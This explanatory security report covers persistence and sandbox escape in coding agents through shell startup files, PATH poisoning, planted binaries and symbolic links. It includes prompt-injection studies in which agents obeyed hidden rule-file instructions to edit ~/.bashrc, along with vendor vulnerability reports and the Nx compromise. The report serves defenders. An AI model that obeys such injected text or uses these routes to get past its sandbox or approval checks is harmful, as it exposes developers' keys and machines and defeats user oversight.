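# Persistence and Sandbox Escape in Coding Agents through Shell Startup Files, Search Paths and Symbolic Links

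## Coding agents, their workspaces and what an attacker can reach

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads a software project, edits its files and runs commands on a developer's machine or a build server. Claude Code (from Anthropic), Codex (from OpenAI) and the code editor Cursor are widely used examples. The developer starts the agent in a project directory, called the workspace, and describes a task in plain language. The agent works on it, often over many steps, under the developer's account. Unless something limits it, the agent has user-level access, which means it can read, write and run whatever the developer can without an administrator password, including private keys, personal settings and every installed program.

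Three ordinary features of Unix-like systems make this access useful to an attacker. A shell startup file, such as ~/.bashrc or ~/.zshrc, holds commands that a shell runs when it starts. PATH is an environment variable that lists, in order, the directories the shell searches when a user types a program's name without a path. A symbolic link is a file that holds another path, which the operating system follows when a program opens the link. An attacker who can alter these can make a familiar command run malicious code or redirect a routine edit to a file outside the project.

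### From a request to a running process

The language model does not act on the machine directly. It usually runs on a provider's servers and returns text, either a reply to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command or change a file. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* calls the program between the user, the model and the tools a "harness". According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026), this program runs a loop in which it takes the user's input, passes it to the model, and gets back tool calls or an answer.

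Suppose a developer asks the agent to rename a function and run the tests. The model returns a request to read a source file. The agent program checks the request, reads the file and sends the contents back. The model returns an edit, and the agent program writes it to disk. Then the model returns a test command, and the agent program starts a shell to run it. The shell finds and starts the test program, which runs the project's own code, and that code may start further programs. All of these local processes run under the developer's account, but only the agent program receives the model's request.

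The agent program, or harness, has to decide what the model's tool calls may do. In *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security*, a review of Claude Code, Cursor and Codex for the security firm NCC Group, Plaskett (2026) says the harness must keep a dangerous tool call from doing something the user did not intend.

### Three controls and the processes they govern

The oldest control is the approval prompt, a dialog in which the agent asks the user to allow one action. It controls the agent program, which waits for the answer before continuing. Once the user approves a command, the prompt does not restrict what that command or the programs it starts can do.

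An allowlist lists commands that the agent may run without asking the user. In Claude Code, a user can write rules that allow, ask or deny, and the program checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules. Claude Code also runs certain commands without asking if it classifies them as read-only. In either case, as with an approval prompt, the agent's own process checks the command before it starts, and the allowlist does not restrict what the command does once it is running.

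The operating system enforces a sandbox on a process while the process runs. Claude Code uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The user sets the limits once instead of approving each command. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes the limits as a list of the files and network domains that commands may touch. They apply to the shell and every process that descends from it, but not to the agent program. Anthropic says that Claude Code's file tools run outside the sandbox, as do its hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments) and its MCP servers (separate programs that supply extra tools). On native Windows, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox.

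This division is easy to get wrong when setting up an agent. The University of Vermont warns in its guidance on Claude Code that restricting one way of reading a file does not automatically restrict another, because the agent's built-in Read tool is subject to the permission rules, while a shell command that prints the same file is also subject to the sandbox. Configuring only the sandbox therefore does not restrict the Read tool.

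Products also differ in whether they turn on a sandbox by default. When Plaskett reviewed them in May 2026, the command-line version of Claude Code came with its sandbox off, while Cursor's desktop editor on macOS came with one on. Codex had separate settings for what the agent can do and when it must ask for permission. All three offered some way to run an action outside the sandbox with the user's permission, so even a sandboxed agent's safety can depend on a person reading a dialog. Plaskett says vendors turned to sandboxes because users were fatigued by too many prompts.

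Project trust, which comes before any of this, is the user's one-time decision to let an agent or editor work normally in a directory. The command-line versions of Claude Code and Cursor prompt the user for it when they enter a new directory, but Cursor's desktop editor does not by default.

### The threat model

The attacker considered here can put text or files where a coding agent will encounter them, but has no administrator rights, no password and no kernel flaw to exploit. The developer is honest but may be busy. The kernel and its sandbox work as designed, although someone may have set the sandbox's limits incorrectly.

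*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) assumes a stronger adversary, one that already controls the model, the agent program and any code the agent writes or runs, and may have planted files and links in the workspace beforehand. This is the right assumption for judging a defence because, as Commey notes, training and input marking make prompt injection less likely to succeed, but attackers who adapt to them keep getting through. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) adds that hijacking a model gains an attacker nothing if the layer that carries out the model's requests refuses them. The situation is the same if the agent itself is treated as the adversary, since it would have the same account, tools and files.

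The organisers of Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest, set similar limits. According to Rashidi, an entry had to work through ordinary use of the agent, through something like a web page or repository the contestant controlled. Jailbreaks that crossed no security boundary did not count, nor did attacks that needed the agent's permission checks switched off. Contestants still demonstrated flaws in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor.

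Prompt injection is one of several ways an attacker can get into this position. It is text in a file, web page or issue that the model treats as an instruction. The attacker needs no prior access to the machine, because the agent supplies the tools and the account. This gives them the equivalent of user-level access, except for actions the controls block.

A malicious repository may not need to persuade the model, because projects carry settings files that agents and editors read, and some settings name programs to run. In versions of Claude Code before 1.0.111, code from an untrusted project could run before the user had accepted the trust dialog (CVE-2025-59536). A later flaw, which Anthropic fixed in version 2.0.65, let a repository extract data, including the user's Anthropic API keys, before the user confirmed trust (CVE-2026-21852). Vendors treat anything that runs before the trust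 decision as a vulnerability. Plaskett reports that once the user has accepted the dialog, vendors regard scripts in the project's settings as the user's own risk. A developer who accepts the dialog just to look at a stranger's code therefore takes on that risk too, which the dialog's single question does not make clear.

An attacker can also get in through packages, because installing a project's dependencies is a normal first step and package managers such as npm can run a package's scripts while installing it. A person who approves the single command "npm install" also approves everything the installation starts. The programming blog Arrange Act Assert describes a chain in which no single file looks harmful: an unremarkable repository, ordinary setup instructions, a command that fails, a helpful recovery step, and code that arrives only at run time.

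The last source is the agent's earlier sessions, because the files they wrote remain and a later session may act on them. Plaskett found that the agents under review loaded their hooks only at start-up, so a hook planted by an attacker does nothing until the next launch, when it runs, typically outside the sandbox.

These attacks don't need administrator rights, because the account that edits source code also owns ~/.zshrc, sets its own PATH and can create links wherever it can write. Administrator rights would add access to system directories and other people's accounts, but on a laptop with one user, the developer's account can already reach most of what an attacker wants (source code, keys, access tokens). The main obstacle is the sandbox, if there is one. A hostile command inside it may be able to write only to the workspace and a temporary directory, so the attacker has to find a way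 from there to the rest of the account.

### Escape and persistence

A sandbox escape occurs when a sandboxed process causes an effect outside the sandbox's limits, either directly or through another program. Persistence is a change that makes hostile code run again after the session that planted it ends.

A single write can both escape the sandbox and persist. Suppose a project contains a file named notes.txt that is really a symbolic link to the developer's ~/.zshrc. The developer asks the agent to add a line to the notes, and the line is a harmless command that prints "hello". When the agent's file tool opens notes.txt, the operating system follows the link, and the line goes into the startup file. If the sandbox confines writes to the workspace, this write is an escape, even though it came through a file tool that the sandbox didn't cover. It is also persistent, because the shell reads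 ~/.zshrc and prints "hello" the next time the developer opens a terminal. Commey includes a similar attack, with a project settings file as the link, in a test suite for agent defences.

Persistence and sandbox escape can also occur separately. A link that leads the agent to read a private key outside the workspace causes an escape without persistence. If an agent running without a sandbox adds a line to ~/.zshrc with the user's approval, it creates persistence, but there is no sandbox to escape. The distinction matters most during cleanup, because closing the agent may stop an escape in progress but doesn't undo changes to a startup file.

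### Names and objects

In the notes example, a check on the path could have passed because the request named notes.txt, which is in the workspace, but the kernel wrote to another file. Commey traces many of the exploits against coding agents to this gap, where a check approves a name and a later step maps that name to an object that may not be the intended one. The table follows Commey's analysis and adds the search for a program through PATH.

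| What the check approves | What takes effect | What connects them |
|---|---|---|
| A file path | The file that the kernel opens | Links, ".." and, on some disks, letter case |
| A program's bare name | The program that runs | The order and contents of the PATH directories |
| A command and its arguments | The behaviour that the options select | The program's own reading of its options |
| A directory | Commands in the settings that git finds there | Git's search for a repository |
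| A file in the workspace | A program that an editor or other tool runs later (a handoff) | That tool's rules for what it runs |
| The text of an approval | The request that finally runs | Anything that changed in between |

An attacker can change what "git diff" does at two points without changing the command the user approved. The first is when the shell searches PATH to decide which file to run as "git". The second is when Git looks for a repository and reads its settings, which can name an external program for showing differences.

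The problem is much older than coding agents. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write in its home directory to record usage statistics. Users could also give it the name of a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing data was lost.

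Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who invoked it, and could not specify which one it was using for a given write. Checking file names would not have fixed this, because the directory held other sensitive files besides the billing file, and some users had good reason to write there. Hardy preferred to use a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises the program to write to it. The program then has no separate name to look up that could lead to a different file.

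A coding agent is a more exposed confused deputy than the one at Tymshare, where the person who chose the file name had an account on the machine. The agent acts with the authority of the developer's account, but the file name may come from a stranger's repository.

Unlike the case Hardy described, a check-to-use race depends on timing. The object that a name refers to changes after a program checks the name but before the program uses it. *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) studied privileged Unix programs that checked whether a user was allowed to write to a file and then opened the file by the same path. If an attacker replaced the file with a link to the password file between the check and the open, the program opened the password file. The attack works because the kernel resolves a path again each time a program uses it, while a file descriptor,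 the handle that a program receives when it opens a file, stays bound to the same file.

Bishop and Dilger gave a rule for when a path is safe to rely on. Let w(I, x) be true if some untrusted user can change what x refers to during the interval I. For a path through directories d₁ to dₙ to a file f,

w(I, d₁/…/dₙ/f) = w(I, d₁) ∨ … ∨ w(I, dₙ) ∨ w(I, f),

where ∨ means "or". One changeable component makes the whole path unreliable, and a symbolic link brings in every component of the path it holds. Their practical test was to look at each component and ask whether its owner is trusted and whether anyone untrusted can write to it. Coding agents undermine that test. The hostile code runs as the developer, who owns the files, so every component can pass while the attacker remains free to swap it.

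Many attacks need no race, because the misleading link is in place before the agent starts. *A rose by any other name or an insane root?* (Vijayakumar, Schiffman and Jaeger, 2012) treated both cases as attacks on name resolution, in which the adversary changes what a name refers to or picks a name whose target is ambiguous. *STING*, also by Vijayakumar, Schiffman and Jaeger, describes a testing tool built on this idea that found 21 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Linux programs. The tool's premise was that such an attack becomes possible whenever the adversary can write to a directory that the victim program also uses, which is true of a workspace by design.

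Researchers have begun to measure the timing problem in agents themselves. Rashidi summarises a study by Lilienthal and Hong, who built a benchmark of 66 tasks and combined several countermeasures. The rate of check-to-use flaws in the agents' executed runs fell only from 12% to 8%. Commey's confinement system works out which object a request will reach before deciding whether to allow it. Commey points out that an attacker who has steered the agent can make it create a link instead of waiting for a convenient one to appear.

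## Shell startup files and code that runs again with every new shell

One line added to a shell startup file is enough for persistence. Bash and zsh read different startup files depending on how the shell is started, so the line may run in only some later shells. For example, it can affect the developer's next terminal without affecting any command that the agent runs.

### Which files bash and zsh read

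Bash is the default shell on most Linux systems, and zsh is the default on macOS. Both classify a shell by whether it is a login shell and whether it is interactive. A login shell starts when a user logs in, or when a program starts a shell with the login option. An interactive shell takes commands from a person at a terminal, whereas a non-interactive shell runs a script or a single command and exits. A shell can be both login and interactive, only one of these, or neither. The table lists the files that each shell reads from the user's home directory, in the order it reads them. It is based on GNU's bash manual and the *Files* chapter of the zsh manual.

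| How the shell starts | Bash reads | Zsh reads |
|---|---|---|
| Login, interactive | The first readable file among ~/.bash_profile, ~/.bash_login and ~/.profile | ~/.zshenv, ~/.zprofile, ~/.zshrc, ~/.zlogin |
| Login, non-interactive | The same as above | ~/.zshenv, ~/.zprofile, ~/.zlogin |
| Interactive, not login | ~/.bashrc | ~/.zshenv, ~/.zshrc |
| Neither | The file that BASH_ENV names, if any | ~/.zshenv |

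Both shells also read system-wide files in /etc, but changing those normally takes administrator rights. Bash login shells often read ~/.bashrc as well, because a typical ~/.bash_profile loads it.

The bottom row matters most for coding agents, because a program running a single command usually starts a shell that is neither a login shell nor interactive. Zsh reads ~/.zshenv even then, unless it is started with the -f option. A line in ~/.zshenv therefore runs in scripts and agent commands where a line in ~/.zshrc would not.

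Bash has no equivalent file in the home directory. Before running a script, it runs the file named in the environment variable BASH_ENV, if that variable is set. Programs pass environment variables to the programs they start, so if ~/.bashrc sets and exports BASH_ENV, every bash script the developer later starts from that terminal runs the named file first. An agent launched from the same terminal also inherits the variable, unless the agent program removes it. Scripts that start bash as sh are an exception, because a non-interactive bash started under that name ignores BASH_ENV and reads no startup files unless it is a login shell.

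Bash reads ~/.bashrc even for a single non-interactive command if it detects that its input comes from a network connection, as it may when the SSH server starts it. An agent that runs a command on a remote machine over SSH can therefore trigger code in ~/.bashrc that the same command would not trigger locally.

Zsh reads its per-user startup files from the directory named in the variable ZDOTDIR, or from the home directory if ZDOTDIR is unset. Because zsh reads ~/.zshenv before the others, a line in that file can set ZDOTDIR and change where zsh looks for the rest. Some developers do this to keep their home directory tidy. On such a machine, someone who inspects ~/.zshrc may not be looking at the file that zsh runs.

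### What a planted line can change

A startup file contains ordinary shell commands, so a planted line can do anything the developer's account can do. It can change PATH or set other environment variables, which change the behaviour of any later program that reads them. It can also start a program in the background, which keeps running while the prompt appears as usual, and each new shell starts another copy.

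Aliases and functions change what a command name runs without changing the program of that name. An alias is text that the shell substitutes for a command word, and a function is a named group of commands. In their introduction to the shell's startup files, Zsh's developers recommend ~/.zshrc for both, and ~/.zshenv for the search path and other important variables. Legitimate startup files therefore already contain many such lines.

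Suppose someone adds this harmless line to ~/.zshrc:

`alias ls='echo hello'`

An alias or function defined in a shell startup file can make "ls" print "hello" in a new terminal instead of listing the files. Inspecting /bin/ls or PATH won't reveal the cause, because neither has changed. The shell substitutes aliases as it reads a command, then looks for a function with that name, then for a built-in command, and searches the PATH directories only if it finds neither.

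The same order of precedence can also cause failures without an attacker, as a bug report about Claude Code shows. The tool mise, which switches between versions of programming languages, defines its own cd, pushd and popd functions to detect when the user changes directory. These functions take precedence over the shell's built-in commands. In GitHub issue 25824, a user reported that Claude Code had copied the three functions into its own shell without a helper that they call, so every agent command that used cd failed.

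Bash ignores aliases in non-interactive shells unless an option turns them on, but functions work in both interactive and non-interactive shells. A planted alias may therefore affect only the commands the developer types, while a planted function can also change a script's behaviour if the script's shell has loaded it.

The built-in command "type ls" reports whether "ls" is an alias, a function or a program, but a hostile startup file could redefine "type" too. It is safer to open a shell that skips the user's startup files, with "bash --norc" or "zsh -f", and read the files from that shell.

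### Whether the line reaches the agent's own commands

Codex used to run each command with "bash -lc", which starts a non-interactive login shell. A change to its source code, OpenAI's *feat: POSIX unification and snapshot sessions*, explains that this shell did not read ~/.bashrc, so the developer's variables and aliases were missing from Codex sessions. With the change, Codex saves a snapshot of the interactive shell's environment to a file under .codex and loads that file before every command. When a snapshot exists, Codex runs commands with "bash -c" instead of "bash -lc".

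Before the snapshot was introduced to fix a usability problem, a function added to ~/.bashrc would usually have affected only the developer's own terminals. With the snapshot, it can also affect the agent's commands, because the copying process can't distinguish a function the developer wrote from one an attacker added.

Claude Code keeps similar snapshots. The user who reported the mise failure traced it to files in ~/.claude/shell-snapshots, which contained functions from the shell used to launch the agent. Little else carries over between commands. According to Anthropic, Claude Code runs each command in a separate process and does not keep environment variables between them. A hostile command that only sets a variable therefore doesn't affect the next command, and an attacker who wants a lasting change has to write to a file.

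On 30 October 2026, Anthropic restricted this copying by changing the agent's shell to clear any inherited alias or function named "which", the command that reports where a program is. It also stopped passing exported functions named "which" or "unsetenv" to the commands that the agent runs. This protects a name that people and programs use to check other names, but it doesn't filter aliases and functions in general, which would also remove settings that developers want the agent to have.

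Agents that other companies build with Anthropic's API can instead have the application keep one bash process running across tool calls, as Anthropic's *bash tool* documentation describes, so that variables and the working directory persist. A function defined by one command would then remain available to the next without a startup file, until the application ended the process.

*Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by NVIDIA's AI Red Team, notes that many sandboxes also need to read files such as ~/.zshrc to reproduce the developer's environment. A line planted in such a file can then run inside the sandbox, where the sandbox's limits apply, and again in the developer's next terminal, where it has full user-level access. Running a startup file in the sandbox without problems is therefore poor evidence that the file is safe.

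### The lifetime of one added line

A coding agent running without a sandbox on a Mac might append the harmless command "echo hello" to ~/.zshrc during a session. Nothing visible happens, because already open shells do not read the file again. If the agent runs its next command in a plain non-interactive zsh, that shell skips ~/.zshrc too. A snapshot taken earlier in the session also lacks the new line. Someone who watches only the rest of the session could reasonably conclude that the edit did nothing.

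The developer then opens a new terminal tab, and zsh prints "hello" in that tab and every later one. If the developer restarts the agent, the result depends on the product. An agent that takes a snapshot of an interactive shell has to start one, which runs the line once. The snapshot would then hold any function or alias that the file defines, but it would not print the greeting before each command.

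A malicious line in ~/.zshrc remains after the developer deletes the repository, uninstalls the agent or removes the package that carried the attack, because the file is in the home directory. The line also survives a restart, but it doesn't run until an interactive zsh starts. This is a weakness for the attacker, because a developer who never opens a terminal never triggers it. If a build server discards the whole machine after each job, the line is deleted too, but if the server keeps the home directory between jobs, the line can remain during someone else's build.

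Deleting the line from the file stops new shells from running it but doesn't reverse what earlier shells did. Open terminals keep their altered functions and variables until they close, background programs keep running, and an agent may still be using an old snapshot. Zsh can also use a compiled copy of a startup file (.zwc) if that copy is newer than the original. A thorough clean-up therefore includes checking the other files in the table and any compiled copies, then opening new terminals and starting a new agent session. Anything else the line fetched or started needs separate investigation.

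### An old technique in the ATT&CK catalogue

Persistence through shell startup files predates coding agents. ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the American research organisation MITRE, lists it as T1546.004, "Unix Shell Configuration Modification". It belongs to the broader technique T1546, which covers code that an event triggers. MITRE's *Event Triggered Execution* page dates the entry to January 2020 and covers Linux and macOS.

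The page describes attackers choosing ~/.bash_profile because bash reads only the first login file it finds. If an account had only ~/.profile, creating ~/.bash_profile makes bash skip the old file, and a developer might notice that the settings in it have stopped working.

Several malware families in the entry used startup files without needing more than user-level access. RotaJakiro, a Linux program, added a command to ~/.bashrc when it ran without administrator rights. XCSSET, which targeted macOS, put its command in a separate file, ~/.zshrc_aliases, and added a line to ~/.zshrc to load it. A person checking ~/.zshrc would have seen only a reference to a plausibly named file of aliases, so cleaning up after an attack like this means following every reference to another file.

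### How often an agent could be made to plant one

Older malware had to be running on a machine before it could edit a shell startup file. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) showed in *Your AI, My Shell* that a coding agent could make the edit for an attacker who supplied only text. They put an instruction in a rule file, which tells an editor's agent how to write code for a project and which developers often download from strangers. GitHub Copilot followed the instruction and, without asking the user to confirm, ran a command that downloaded content and changed ~/.bashrc.

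That was a single demonstration. For the main experiment, the researchers built AIShellJack, a test system with 314 attack instructions covering 70 ATT&CK techniques. They took the commands from Atomic Red Team, an open collection that defenders use to test their monitoring, and rewrote the descriptions to remove openly hostile words. They paired five real rule files with matching public projects, tried every instruction in each file, and asked the editor to refactor the code according to the rules. Each test ran once, in a new editor session, for at most three minutes.

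Cursor, set to choose a model automatically, carried out between 66.9% and 84.1% of the attacks, depending on the project. On the one project used to compare products, Cursor carried out 83.4%, while Copilot carried out 52.2% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 41.1% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The persistence category contained 37 of the 314 instructions. Across the five projects, Cursor carried out 116 of 185 attempts, or 62.7%, the second-lowest rate of the eleven categories. Results ranged from 16 of 37 on each of two Python projects to 30 of 37 on a C++ project. Nine instructions fell under T1546, the parent of the startup-file entry. The five combinations of editor and model each carried out between four and nine of these. Copilot with Claude 4 Sonnet carried out all nine, even though its overall rate was well below Cursor's. These counts can't establish a success rate for ~/.bashrc edits alone, because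 T1546 includes triggers other than startup files and each combination had only nine cases.

The headline rates also include partial successes, because the scoring program counted an attack as successful if the agent ran a command that partly matched the intended one. When two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, the program had identified attacks correctly in 99.1% of cases, but only 89.6% of the successful attacks had fully done what the attacker wanted. This matters for persistence because a partial edit may leave nothing behind. If the same share held for the persistence instructions, the rate of completed attacks would be about 56%.

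The researchers switched on automatic approval and removed all command restrictions, so the experiment measured whether the agent would obey, not whether a user or a sandbox would have stopped it. This setup favored the attack, but the plain instructions worked against it because they had none of the disguise that a determined attacker might use. Wording still mattered a great deal. In a smaller test with 20 instructions, the standard framing worked 15 times, one weaker version worked once, and another never worked.

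An approval prompt for terminal commands would not necessarily have stopped the attack. In a further test, Liu and colleagues told the agent to write the command into the project's source code instead of running it directly. The file contained the hostile pattern in 277 of 314 cases. A developer who later ran the program would also have run the command, and a command that edits ~/.bashrc would have worked as well from the program as from the agent's terminal.

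These figures describe Cursor 1.2.2 and Visual Studio Code 1.102 with models from the first half of 2025. Both the models and the controls have changed since, so the figures are not an estimate for current products. Plaskett's review found that by May 2026 Cursor's desktop editor on macOS had a sandbox on by default. A sandbox that confines writes to the workspace blocks a direct edit to ~/.bashrc even when the model has accepted the hostile instruction. In October 2026 Anthropic added a setting to Claude Code that makes its file tools refuse any path outside the working directories, in every permission mode. The setting does not cover shell commands like the one in the Copilot demonstration, which require a sandbox or a rule on commands to block.

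### What the Nx compromise did to startup files

On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a software build tool installed about six million times a week. Strumpflohner reports in *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's account of the incident, that these versions were on the npm registry for four hours. When someone installed one, a script automatically searched the computer for credentials and uploaded any it found to public repositories under the victim's GitHub account.

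The same script added a line to both ~/.zshrc and ~/.bashrc. CIRCL's *MAL 2025 41440* (2025), a copy of the Nx maintainers' advisory hosted by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, describes the line as a command to shut down the computer with administrator rights. Each new terminal would prompt for the user's password and shut down the machine if the user entered it. Socket's *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* reports instead that every new terminal causes an immediate shutdown. The maintainers' version fits a normal configuration, in which sudo, the program that grants administrator rights, requires a password, while Socket's would be correct on a machine whose owner had disabled that requirement.

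The script in this attack added the line to the startup files itself, so the persistence did not depend on persuading a model. The script also tried to use the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q to find interesting files. The advisory lists AI agents, editors and editor extensions among the less obvious ways a package can get installed. One extension, Nx Console, installed the latest version of Nx just to check its version number, so some developers ran the malicious script by opening their editor.

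The shutdown line would have alerted many victims the first time they opened a terminal. A less obvious line would have run with the same access and could have gone unnoticed for much longer. The registry had removed the first group of malicious versions by 10:44 that evening, but updating Nx after that did not repair the altered startup files. As a separate step, the maintainers told compromised users to check ~/.zshrc and ~/.bashrc for unfamiliar lines and delete them.

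### Restricting who can write to these files

The only mitigation MITRE lists for T1546.004 is to make the startup files immutable so that only certain administrators can change them. This works against an attacker with user-level access, but it also blocks the developer and the many installers that edit these files for legitimate reasons. For detection, MITRE suggests looking for a change to a startup file followed by unusual programs or network connections when the next shell opens. Looking for both produces fewer false alarms than watching for edits alone, but the alert comes only after the planted code has run.

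NVIDIA's red team recommends restricting the agent rather than the user's account. It wants the operating system to block the agent from writing outside the workspace. It also wants an organisation-wide list of sensitive files, such as ~/.zshrc, that the agent may not change even if the user approves. The developer can still edit these files by hand. If a product allows exceptions, NVIDIA says it should require approval every time. Otherwise, a developer who lets the agent add an alias to ~/.zshrc may also be approving later edits, including one that comes from a stranger's repository.

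## How a poisoned search path changes which program runs

A line in a startup file can change PATH for every later shell, but an attacker may not need to edit a startup file. A project setting can change PATH for a single agent session, and on Windows a file in the project folder can run in place of an installed program even if PATH is unchanged. Security researchers reported both methods in coding agents in 2026, and several vendors replied that the findings were not vulnerabilities.

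PATH poisoning means changing the list of directories that a system searches for programs, or the contents of a directory on that list, so that a familiar command name runs a different program. Binary planting is the usual term for putting a program where such a search will find it.

### From a bare name to a program

If no alias, function or built-in command matches a name, bash looks for a file. It first checks a cache of the programs it has already located in that shell. If the name isn't there, bash goes through the PATH directories from left to right and runs the first executable file with that name. Bash skips the search if the name contains a slash, as in /usr/bin/git.

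Bash caches the location of each program it runs, which can delay an attack. It empties the cache when PATH changes, but not when a new file appears in one of the PATH directories. Suppose a developer has already run git in an open terminal, and someone then puts another program called git in an earlier PATH directory. The open terminal keeps running the old program, while any new shell runs the planted one. An agent that starts a new shell for each command always begins with an empty cache, so it may run the planted program before the developer does.

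Programs can also start other programs without a shell. Aliases and functions then have no effect, and the program is found only by searching PATH. Coding agents do this, for example, when they run git at start-up to collect information about the project. The model doesn't request these calls, so the user sees no approval prompt for them.

For a harmless example, take a project in /home/dev/shop with a directory named bin, and a PATH of /home/dev/shop/bin:/usr/bin:/bin. The bin directory holds an executable file named git with these contents:

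```
#!/bin/sh
echo "wrapper ran"
exec /usr/bin/git "$@"
```

When the developer types "git status", the shell finds this file before it reaches /usr/bin. The wrapper prints "wrapper ran", and then exec replaces the wrapper with the real git, which receives the original arguments and prints the usual status report. Without the echo line, the output and the exit code would be the same as on a clean machine. An approval prompt for the command would also look the same.

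The wrapper runs with the permissions of whoever called it and receives the same environment variables and input that the real git would. Git records whether a file is executable, so on Linux and macOS a cloned copy of the wrapper is ready to run. Running `type -a git` reveals the wrapper by listing every match in PATH order, with the workspace copy first.

### Who has to be able to write what

To attack through a new directory at the front of PATH, an attacker must change whatever sets PATH for the victim's process (a startup file, a project's agent settings, or the current shell) and put a program in that directory. If an agent accepts PATH from project settings, the author of a repository can supply both the PATH setting and the program.

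If a directory on the search path is writable, an attacker only has to add one file to it. A common example is ~/.local/bin, where Python's package installer and other tools put programs for a single user. If it comes before /usr/bin, a file named git in it runs instead of the system's git. If it comes after, the attacker can only use names that no earlier directory contains. Any process running as the developer can write to ~/.local/bin unless a sandbox blocks it. Other users may also be able to write to a shared directory on the path.

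A relative entry in the search path, such as "." or "./bin", refers to a different place each time the shell changes directory. A stray colon at either end of the search path creates an empty entry, which also means the current directory. Once such an entry is present, the attacker only has to write to a directory where the developer or the agent will later run commands, which the author of any repository that the developer clones can do.

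Windows can create the same exposure without any entry in PATH. Brabandt notes in *patch 9.1.1948*, for the text editor Vim, that the older command interpreter, cmd.exe, looks in the current directory before it searches PATH, whereas PowerShell does not run programs from the current directory by bare name. Programs that start other programs directly may follow a different order. dolmen (2021), a contributor to the Go programming language, pointed out that Windows has several ways of resolving a program's name, and that the one suggested for graphical programs involves more than PATH. A developer who tests a name in PowerShell therefore can't assume that an editor would find the same file. Where the current directory comes first, the attacker only needs a file with the right name in the project's top folder.

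CWE, MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses, has two entries for these cases. CWE-426, "Untrusted Search Path", covers programs that use a search path from an outside source, such as a PATH that comes from a repository. CWE-427, "Uncontrolled Search Path Element", covers programs whose search path is fixed but includes a location where an attacker can write, such as a writable ~/.local/bin. The current-directory search on Windows fits CWE-427 at least as well as CWE-426, but researchers often file it under CWE-426, so searching a vulnerability database for only one of them can miss relevant entries. ATT&CK lists the abuse of PATH as T1574.007.

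### A project setting that replaced git in Claude Code

Codex requires users to review a project's hooks before it runs them. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) describes a search for other ways a repository could run code as soon as a developer opened it. The researchers found one in Claude Code that used PATH.

A Claude Code project can include a settings file that defines environment variables for the session and the processes it starts. The researchers used that file to put the project's own bin directory ahead of the system directories in PATH. They added a wrapper named git to bin, which wrote a line to a log and then called the real git. After the user trusted the project, Claude Code ran git to gather information about the repository, and the PATH search found the wrapper first. This happened before the user typed a prompt, and it required no model response or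 command approval.

The first entry on that PATH was relative, which suits an attacker because the author of a repository can't know where each developer will clone it. The wrapper was also likely to run outside any sandbox, because the agent program itself launched it.

Datadog describes a single test and doesn't give the version of Claude Code. Even so, one success is stronger evidence here than it would be for a prompt injection, which depends on how the model responds. The wrapper ran because of a setting and a file lookup, which work the same way each time unless Anthropic changes them.

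According to a changelog entry, Claude Code on Windows now skips relative PATH entries, network locations and links that lead to a network share when it starts a program itself. This lookup also picks up PATH changes from settings, according to the same entry, so an absolute directory in a settings file can still affect it. The entry covers only Windows, and the PATH in Datadog's example has the form used on macOS and Linux, so the entry doesn't establish that Anthropic has blocked the method Datadog tested.

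### Planted programs on Windows

Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber tested coding tools on Windows for the security company Cymulate (*When AI Tools Become the Backdoor*, 2026). They found four that would run a planted program from the workspace instead of the installed one. The table gives the vendors' responses as of 4 June 2026.

| Tool | Program sought | When the planted copy ran | Vendor's response |
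|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor CLI | npx.exe | When the user sent a prompt after a restart, so after any trust prompt | Closed the report as informative |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | git.exe and which.exe | At start-up, before the trust prompt | Paid a bounty, lowered the severity to low, promised no fix |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | git.exe | At launch; order relative to a trust prompt unclear | Accepted the finding as valid, released no patch |
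| Codex desktop app | git.exe | When the user opened the folder; order relative to a trust prompt unclear | Closed the report as not applicable |

The Copilot CLI result is the clearest failure of a security control, because the planted program ran before the trust prompt appeared. In the Codex app, the program ran outside the sandbox, with access to everything the developer's account could reach.

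Cursor CLI had a second weakness that made the first easier to exploit. Its file-writing tool could turn text from the model into a working Windows program without asking the user or showing that the new file was executable. An instruction hidden in a web page or a README could therefore lead the agent to create the planted program itself. After a restart, the user's next prompt made Cursor CLI look for npx, a tool that runs JavaScript packages, and it found the planted copy in the workspace. Kalendarov and colleagues showed both steps, so the attack did not need a repository that already contained an executable.

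A similar flaw in Cursor's desktop editor attracted more attention. According to *Cursor 0day* (2026), by the AI security company Mindgard, the editor ran a file named git.exe from a project's top folder as soon as the developer opened the project, without involving a model. Mindgard demonstrated this with a renamed copy of the Windows Calculator. More Calculator windows appeared while the project stayed open, because the editor kept calling git.

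Mindgard's process log shows that Cursor was running a routine git command that finds the top folder of a repository. The log doesn't show whether Cursor itself searched the workspace or passed the name "git" to Windows without a path, and Windows then searched the current directory. Mindgard's founder told The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, that he thought the second explanation was more likely but hadn't verified it. He also said that VS Code, the editor Cursor is based on, does not behave this way.

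Mindgard reported the flaw on 15 December 2025. Cursor's bug bounty programme closed the report in January as out of scope, then reopened it after reproducing the behaviour. Mindgard says its later requests for an update went unanswered. It published the details on 14 July 2026, and three days later the flaw was assigned the identifier CVE-2026-63093. VulnCheck's *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026), the record for that identifier, rates the flaw as high severity.

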